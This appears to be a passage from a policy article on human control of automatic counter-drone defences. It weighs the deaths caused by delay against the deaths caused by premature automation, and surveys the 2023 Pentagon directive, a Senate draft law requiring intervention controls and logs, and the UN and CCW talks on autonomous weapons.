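Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued against restraint in two orders on drones. In the second, dated 5 November 2026, he wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. Officials must record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. The order concerns slow approvals for buying and using weapons. It does not call for removing people from firing decisions, but its argument against delay applies to those decisions too.

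The argument is serious. In the break-even example, if 10% of attacks are unlisted, the staffed defence lets through 330 of every 1,000 attacks and the automatic one lets through 135. If each attack that gets through kills one person on average, 195 more people die under the staffed defence. Those deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify which people the faster defence would have saved. Hegseth's record would at least show some of the delays.

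Automating too quickly can also kill people. If 60% of attacks are unlisted, the automatic defence lets through 560 of every 1,000 and the staffed one 480, so removing the crew leads to 80 more deaths. Neither total includes friendly aircraft that the defence shoots down by mistake, such as the two that Patriot hit in 2003. An army that expands automatic fire quickly may also install the same software everywhere before it discovers a fault in it.

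Recording only delays would bias decisions towards haste. Recording mistaken shots and near misses just as carefully would correct this, and a draft defence law before Congress would require something close to it. The law would create a central collection of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). With both records, commanders could estimate how much harm an extra minute of human judgement causes and how much it prevents.

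### Rules in force and under negotiation

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the directive, told reporters it does not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

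On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum ordering an update. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update could bring a major policy change. The 90-day deadline fell on 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 version still appears to be in force, so a fully automatic defence would need approval from senior officials.

The draft law that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would set more specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. The weapons would have to record how they selected targets. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, while urging the Pentagon to make the most of autonomy elsewhere.

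The draft requires a way for people to intervene but doesn't require anyone to be on duty, so an army might comply with a control room that is usually empty. It would still have to install the controls, which would make it much easier to bring a crew back. The Pentagon's testing office would also have to check that the weapons work "against adaptive adversaries", although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

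International rules are further off. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that in October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, and a Peruvian ambassador proposed finishing a draft treaty by 2028. The decision was up to the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who met in Geneva in November.

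States agreed to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to write them (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026), but they did not agree to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

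The experts' draft is due at about the same time as Golden Dome's first phase, so engineers will settle much of the design before governments agree on rules, if they ever do. Planners who include manual controls and detailed records from the start would probably find it easier to comply with any later rules, and could use the records to judge their own defence.
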